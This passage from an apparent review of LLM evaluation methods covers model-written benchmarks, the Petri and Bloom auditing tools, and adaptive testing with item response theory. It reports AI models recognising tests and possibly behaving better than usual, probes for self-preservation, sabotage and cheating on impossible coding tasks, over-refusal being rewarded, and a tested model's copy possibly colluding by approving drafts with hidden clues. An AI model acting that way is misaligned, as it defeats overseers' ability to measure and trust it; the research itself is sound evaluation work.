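The bias was at most 0.15 places when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. Xu and colleagues also report almost no bias on general chat requests in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about 0.2 places in both languages, as much as in Bemba.

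This kind of bias matters most when models are close in ability. GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude all ranked three clearly weaker open models in the same order, although GPT-4.1 placed the last of them, Qwen3-32B, somewhat lower than Gemini and Claude did.

### Repetition and gaps in coverage

Part of the bias in the translation experiment came from repetitive writing. The prompt asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, but 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's repeated the same short sequences of words at least ten times. None of Claude's did, though their vocabulary was less varied than that of texts by people. A model did better at translating its own repetitive texts than the other models did.

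Xu and colleagues tested a filter that kept the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts. When a separate program did the grading, the bias was smaller with these texts than with a random 50. It fell from 0.21 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.24 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and a bias of 0.05 disappeared for Claude. When the models graded their own tests, the filter made no significant difference for GPT-4.1.

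Asking a model to avoid repeating itself isn't enough in English either. Islam and colleagues showed Gemini every question it had already written for a chapter and told it not to reuse an idea or method. Their program still removed 104 of about 790 corporate finance questions (13%) as near-duplicates.

A model that isn't given topics also tends to write questions about familiar ones, as Li and colleagues found with GPT-4. Generating questions chapter by chapter from a textbook avoids this. Islam and colleagues measured coverage on a scale from 0, where every question is about one topic, to 1, where the questions are spread evenly. Their machine learning test scored 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the 85 machine learning questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.68 for the 21 in Humanity's Last Exam. The comparison is unfair to small sets, because with about 50 topics, 21 questions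 can't score above 0.78 however they are spread. Even a score of 1 would mean only that the test covers the chosen textbooks evenly.

### Obscure and ambiguous questions

A program that searches for questions models get wrong may find bad questions instead of important weaknesses. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing only topics whose Wikipedia articles had at least 500,000 views. But a question about a well-known topic can still be obscure. One published example, about the end-Permian mass extinction, is "What is the 13C / 12C ratio of buried sedimentary organic matter below normal?" The expected answer is "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". The wording is garbled, and few people who know a lot about the extinction would remember the figure.

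Another question is what major advantage Fordism brought to industrial production. The answer in the key is that it reduced the number of workers a factory needed. A model could reasonably answer that Fordism made goods cheaper, and a grader following the key would mark this wrong.

The crowdworkers rated AutoBencher's questions about as important as MMLU's on average, so these examples may not be typical. Wrong answer keys explain only a small part of the difficulty. In history, for example, the best model failed 44% of the questions, and about 7% had errors. But nobody has measured how much of the remaining difficulty comes from vague or trivial questions.

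Islam and colleagues had their models add missing definitions to the questions and remove phrases such as "according to the chapter". Their experts judged all the sampled questions clear and relevant. This is encouraging, though the questions came from textbooks that the experts or their colleagues had chosen as good sources.

### Testing behaviour without an answer key

Developers also want to know how a model behaves, for example whether it deceives users or helps them do harm. For harmful requests, AutoBencher treats refusal as the only correct response. People agreed that 98.4% of its requests were harmful. Models complied with 38% of them on average, compared with 28% for HarmBench, an existing set.

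Even this answer key is debatable. In one example, a user asks which psychological tricks a cryptocurrency scam used, supposedly to study consumer behaviour. AutoBencher counts the reply "scarcity, social proof, urgency, fear of missing out (FOMO), and authority" as unsafe, but a newspaper article about the scam might contain the same list. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get full marks.

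Most behaviour is harder to score against an answer key. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes they can communicate telepathically with their pet. A good reply should bring the user back to reality without being unkind, and many different replies would do that.

Anthropic has released two tools for such tests. One, Petri, explores a model's behaviour broadly. A person writes a short description of a scenario, and an auditor model plays the user over several turns and invents the results of any tools that the tested model calls. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with misuse and other behaviours. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see Petri's results as neutral.

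Bloom measures one chosen behaviour in depth. A model studies a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, acts them out with the tested model, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model on each behaviour. Preparing the tests took only a few days.

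### How well the judges agree with people

Bloom's developers checked its judge models by scoring 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of the 11 models compared, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Because the sample was small, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The developers had also adjusted the judges' instructions to fix mistakes that these two models made, so other models might do better with instructions written for them.

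The scores need to agree, but the scenarios also need to bring out the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues tested this by instructing models to show ten unusual traits, such as flattery or growing ever more cheerful. Without seeing the instructions, Bloom gave the altered model clearly higher scores than the ordinary one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. Because these traits came from explicit instructions, they may be easier to find than tendencies a model picked up in training.

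The results also depend on which model writes and acts out the scenarios. The average scores of the normal and the increasingly cheerful model differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 points when other models played the user. In a test of political bias, Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models, while GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral. In a test of whether models favour themselves, changing how much the evaluating model reasoned changed the ranking of three of the four Claude models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed the least biased.

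In Bloom's comparison of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.1 did all the writing, acting and judging, including for other Claude models. Because model-written translation tests show self-bias, a comparison of different companies' models is more convincing with several evaluators. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each auditor ran every tested model through 181 scenarios. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since the absolute rates depend on which scenarios people happened to write.

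### Scenarios that look like tests

In Bloom's four main tests, three Claude models and Grok 4 repeatedly mentioned that they might be in an evaluation. A low rate of bad behaviour from one of these models could mean that it usually behaves well or that it detected the test and behaved better than usual.

Some clues that a scenario is a test come from the setting, such as a file that looks planted or a user who behaves strangely. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios to remove such clues and added a model that sends unrealistic auditor messages back for rewriting. The two changes together produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. As a side effect, opportunities for misbehaviour became less obvious, and some models missed them. A lower rate of misbehaviour after such a change may therefore mean that fewer models noticed the opportunity.

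A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore measured realism differently, by showing a judge model a Petri transcript next to a transcript of real use and asking it which was the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly, so a perfectly realistic test would score 50%.

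In scenarios that tempted a coding agent to cheat on an impossible task, ordinary Petri tests scored 4.6% for realism in a comparison with real transcripts. Giving the auditor real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool descriptions and code raised the score to 32.8%. The tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat at a significantly different rate in the more realistic version. Suspicion of being tested may have had little effect on its behavior, or it may have remained suspicious enough to behave the same way. The real transcripts came from one researcher's coding work, so the figures may not apply to other uses.

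More realistic materials help less when the task itself is suspicious. In another scenario, a model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Using real materials alone left the win rate near zero. Kissane and colleagues raised it to 15.0% by rewriting the scenario, and to 19.3% by also using the real materials. Making such a scenario fully ordinary would remove the dilemma it is supposed to test.

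The judge also often mistook real conversations for tests, especially when they involved harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned being tested in about 1% of their replies to real harmful requests. If a model also treats dangerous requests as tests in ordinary use, its behaviour in a test may predict its real behaviour better than its remarks about being tested would suggest.

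Newer methods test a model inside the software it would use in a real job. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool built on Petri that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Dish, an addition to Petri, runs the model with its real system prompt and surrounding software. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) found that Dish made coding tests more realistic but didn't reduce how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they were being tested.

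The same paper reports better results from having the auditor revise each message before sending it. Another copy of the tested model criticises the drafts and picks the most realistic one. This made models less likely to mention a test, but it gives the tested model some influence over its own test. The model could help its other copies recognise tests by approving drafts with clues that only they would notice.

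## Choosing items adaptively

An adaptive test uses a model's answers so far to decide which item to give it next. Some researchers use adaptive tests to measure a model's ability with as few items as possible, and others use them to find items that the model fails.

In both cases the share of correct answers loses its usual meaning. An efficient test gives each model items that the model passes about half the time, so a weak model and a strong one may both score near 50%. A search for failures pushes the score as low as it can. The efficient test corrects for this by accounting for each item's difficulty, but a search for failures usually does not.

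### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The correction comes from item response theory, the statistical model that Land and Bikel used to find suspicious answer keys. In a common version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and exp is the exponential function. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the probability rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. Zero on the scale is usually the average ability of the models used to estimate the difficulties. Some versions add a third number for each item, the chance that even a very weak model gets it right.

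The amount that one answer tells the tester about θ is

information = a²P(1 − P)

An item that the model has a 50% chance of passing provides 0.25a² of information. An item it has a 95% chance of passing provides 0.0475a², about a fifth as much. Twenty such easy items therefore provide about as much information as four at the model's level. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

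Models with the same score can get different ability estimates, because answers to items with a high discrimination parameter (*a*) count for more. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate did better on the harder items, which also discriminated better.

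### Three steps of an adaptive test

Before the test, researchers run many models on the whole pool of items to estimate a and b for each item, which is called calibration. Suppose a is 2 for every item, and the tester starts with an ability estimate of 0 and a standard error of 1. At each step, the tester gives the unused item with the most information at the current estimate, which here is the item whose difficulty is closest to that estimate.

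| Step | Difficulty of the item | Answer | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Correct | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Correct | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.53 |

The fourth item would have a difficulty of about 0.6. The test ends after a fixed number of items or when the standard error is small enough. With items like these, reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 10 items, and reaching 0.1 takes about 100.

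### How much adaptive tests save

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested this method on six models at many points during their pretraining. They calibrated six benchmarks on the results of 102 other models. To check whether a short test measured the intended ability, they used it to predict a model's rank on a different benchmark of the same ability. The table shows how many places the prediction was off on average.

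| Items per benchmark | Random items, ordinary score | Random items, ability estimate | Adaptive items, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptively chosen items predicted ranks slightly better than 500 random items with ordinary scoring. With 500 items, nearly all of the improvement came from the scoring rather than the adaptive choice. Adaptive choice did more to stabilize the results. With 100 items, scores fluctuated about a third as much between training checkpoints as they did with random items.

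The method also avoids most items with wrong answer keys, because strong models fail these items about as often as weak ones do, so the items have a low discrimination parameter a. Random samples of 100 MMLU items contained an average of 0.75 items with known wrong keys, compared with 0.01 for adaptive samples.

Li and colleagues calibrated their system, ATLAS, on a much larger group, 3,467 to 4,680 models per benchmark. ATLAS gives each model at least 30 items and normally stops when the standard error falls to a chosen limit, 0.1 for the results below. The errors reported are average differences from the result on the whole pool.

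| Benchmark | Items in pool | Items used | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Score error, ATLAS | Score error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |
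| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |

ATLAS used less than 1% of HellaSwag and estimated ability better than 100 random items did. This advantage mostly disappears for estimates of the ordinary percentage score. On GSM8K, 100 random items gave a clearly better estimate of that score when the same statistical model filled in the missing answers.

The estimates are also less precise than the stopping rule suggests. A standard error of 0.1 implies an average error of about 0.08, but the average error was nearly twice that on three of the benchmarks. This was partly because Li and colleagues used one formula for the short test and another for the whole pool. Using the same formula for both lowered the error on HellaSwag to 0.087 but left it near 0.14 on WinoGrande and GSM8K.

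Adaptive testing also works for tasks such as summarising and translation, where answers get a score between 0 and 1. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) ranked groups of four models, and stopped testing when they were confident of the order of every neighbouring pair or the budget ran out. With 2% of the items, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the full results was 0.75, so about one pair in eight was in the wrong order. Choosing items at random, with the same amount of testing, put about one pair in five in the wrong order. These savings leave out the work of calibration, which they outweigh only after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset.

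### Calibrating on older models

The models used for calibration are necessarily older than those people most want to test. When Li and colleagues calibrated ARC on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average ability error rose from 0.084 to 0.126.

A stronger model can also run out of useful items. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that outperforms those models will soon reach these items, and the test then can't rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the calibration regularly.

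Newer models may also have a different pattern of strengths. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the results of 66 models on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, using the contest sites' labels of easy, medium and hard. Models released after September 2024 solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with the 18% or so predicted from their results on easy and medium ones. The difference corresponds to 0.40 units on the ability scale. An adaptive test that gave these models mainly hard problems, with difficulties estimated on older models, would therefore overestimate their ability on easy and medium problems. The effect is modest, however, and in a separate dataset of longer tasks, Meng and colleagues found that a single rising ability explained most of the apparent shift towards harder tasks.

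Calibration on too few models gives unreliable results even for models of the same age. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) divided their 192 models into two halves and estimated each item's discrimination (*a*) separately in each half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised the figure to 68%. Unreliable estimates are a problem for adaptive tests because they select the items with the highest *a*, including those whose estimates are high by chance.

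### When one ability isn't enough

The formula gives each model a single θ, so it assumes that a model better at some items is better at all of them, apart from chance. This is a reasonable approximation for MMLU. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimates a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in the other subjects.

 

A single scale fits safety benchmarks poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on eight of them, and one common factor explained only 47% of the variation. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that merely look harmful, a trade-off that a single safety score would hide. Choosing items adaptively still worked well within a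 single benchmark. On several of the eight, about ten items were enough to recover the full score, 97% to 99% fewer than in the whole benchmark.

Translating an item can also change its discrimination. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.10 between the discrimination values (*a*) of the same MGSM problems in different languages. Estimation error may explain some of this disagreement, but a tester shouldn't assume that an item bank calibrated in English will work in Japanese.

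### How leaked items distort the estimate

If many of the calibration models have seen an item, it looks easier than it is, and a model that has not seen it loses more credit than it should for failing it. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool that searches the web for benchmark questions, found lower difficulty and lower discrimination among contaminated items. The low discrimination helps, because an adaptive test will rarely choose such items. But if only the strongest models had seen an item, it would seem to separate strong models from weak ones very well, and the test would choose it often.

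A leak that affects only the model being tested is harder to avoid. Exposure can raise the chance of passing by at most 5 percentage points on an item the model would have passed 95% of the time, but by up to 50 points on an item at its level, which it would have passed half the time. An adaptive test consists mostly of items at the model's level. If a model has seen a random 10% of the pool and always passes those items, a long adaptive test will overestimate its ability by about 0.22/a. When a is 2, the error is 0.11, slightly more than the standard error at which ATLAS stops.

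An unusual pattern of answers could reveal the problem, since a model that passes hard items and fails easy ones doesn't fit the formula. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used such a check to detect models they had told to be especially cautious on some items in a safety test. It caught at least 80% of these cases at a false-alarm rate of 10%. They didn't try it on leaked items, and it would have less evidence in an adaptive test, because a strong model gets few easy items.

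### Dynabench and the search for failures

People searched for models' failures before other models could. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website that researchers at Facebook and several universities built for this purpose. A person writes an item, sees a current model's answer at once, and keeps trying until the model gets one wrong. Other people check that the model really was wrong. Developers then train a better model, partly on the new items, and the next round begins.

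The first four tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another and recognising hate speech. People found confirmed errors with 33% to 44% of the items they wrote. On the sentence task, models that scored over 90% on ordinary tests scored no higher than 50% on the later rounds. These models are long obsolete, but the results showed that a model could score high on a fixed test and still make many errors the test didn't reveal.

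Models can now do much of the searching for failures. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) tests assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. Its program uses the results of earlier questions to plan new ones, and it found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing. The questions were natural, with no tricks meant to confuse the assistant.

Like AutoBencher, these programs can find faulty items instead of real weaknesses, and according to *ProbeLLM* (2026), many earlier systems didn't check for this. Suppose a program writes 1,000 items, 20 of which have wrong answer keys, and the model fails 5% of the other 980. If the model answers the 20 faulty items correctly, the program will report 69 failures, and 29% of them will be mistakes in the test, even though only 2% of the items were faulty.

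### Failure rates in a search and in ordinary use

Suppose that 99% of users' questions to a meeting assistant are routine, and that it fails 1% of these. The other 1% involve meetings across several time zones, and it fails half of them. Its failure rate in ordinary use is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% = 1.5%

A search program soon discovers the time zones and spends 80% of its questions on them. It finds a failure rate of

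0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 1% = 40.2%

Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of questions. If the developer halves the failures on time zones, the rate in the search falls from 40% to 20%, while the rate in use falls only from 1.5% to 1.2%. A tester who knew how common each kind of question was could convert one rate into the other if the search picked questions at random within each kind. The search usually isn't random in this way, because it also selects the hardest questions of each kind.

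A search is still better for finding out whether a serious failure is possible. A random sample of 100 questions from ordinary use would have a 37% chance of containing no questions about time zones. The search rate may also be more relevant when users are looking for failures, as people who want help with a crime might be.

### Items chosen against one model

Suppose two equally good models each fail 20 of 100 items, and 8 of those items are failed by both. If a tester keeps only the 20 items that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 60%. The new test is harder for both models, but the difference between their scores comes entirely from how the tester chose the items.

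Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each model in turn to filter out the easy items from four datasets, then ranked all 18 on the remaining items. Almost every model except the weakest fell several places when it was the filter, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. On one dataset, where guessing would give about 33%, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. With scores so close together, a few items could change the ranking.

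The filters also favoured items on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these may have been hard, but others were probably ambiguous or mislabelled.

Kiela and colleagues suggest using several different models to choose the items, and also testing on earlier rounds and ordinary benchmarks. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring the items' difficulty with the model that chose them. An item that every model fails doesn't help rank them. *Evaluation-as-Search* found 124 such items, but the assistants it tested were all GPT models, so other companies' models might pass them.

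### Item exposure

An adaptive test reveals fewer items in each run. A developer whose model takes ATLAS's HellaSwag test sees about 41 items instead of 5,600. This helps prevent contamination only if the item bank is secret, and ATLAS's item banks are public, so developers can train on them directly.

Adaptive tests keep choosing the same informative items, which gives those items high exposure, the share of tests in which an item appears. Even a secret pool therefore stops being useful sooner than one would expect from these numbers. On HellaSwag, the tests ATLAS gave any two models shared 11% of their items on average, compared with less than 1% if it had chosen items at random. The overlap is much greater in small pools. The college chemistry pool has 77 items, and reaching a standard error of 0.1 required all of them, so every model took the same test.

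Designers can spread the exposure by adding randomness. ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) describes the Sympson-Hetter method, which sometimes withholds an item the program has selected, so that popular items don't appear too often. Both methods slightly reduce precision, and Sympson-Hetter may do little to increase the use of neglected items.

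Calibration exposes far more items than any single test, because researchers have to give every new item to many models. They can keep the items secret by calibrating only on open models, but the strongest models are often closed, and without them the hardest items are difficult to calibrate.

Some items therefore have to stay private and be replaced if they leak. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) published 615 of the 820 reasoning problems in *GIM* and kept 205 private. Because all the problems are on one scale, a tester can estimate a model's ability separately from each set, and a higher estimate on the public set suggests a leak. The published intervals for the whole test are about ±0.05, so if the problems are equally informative, a gap of less than about 0.12 could be chance. Replacing a problem takes about 11 hours of expert work, plus the time to calibrate the new one.
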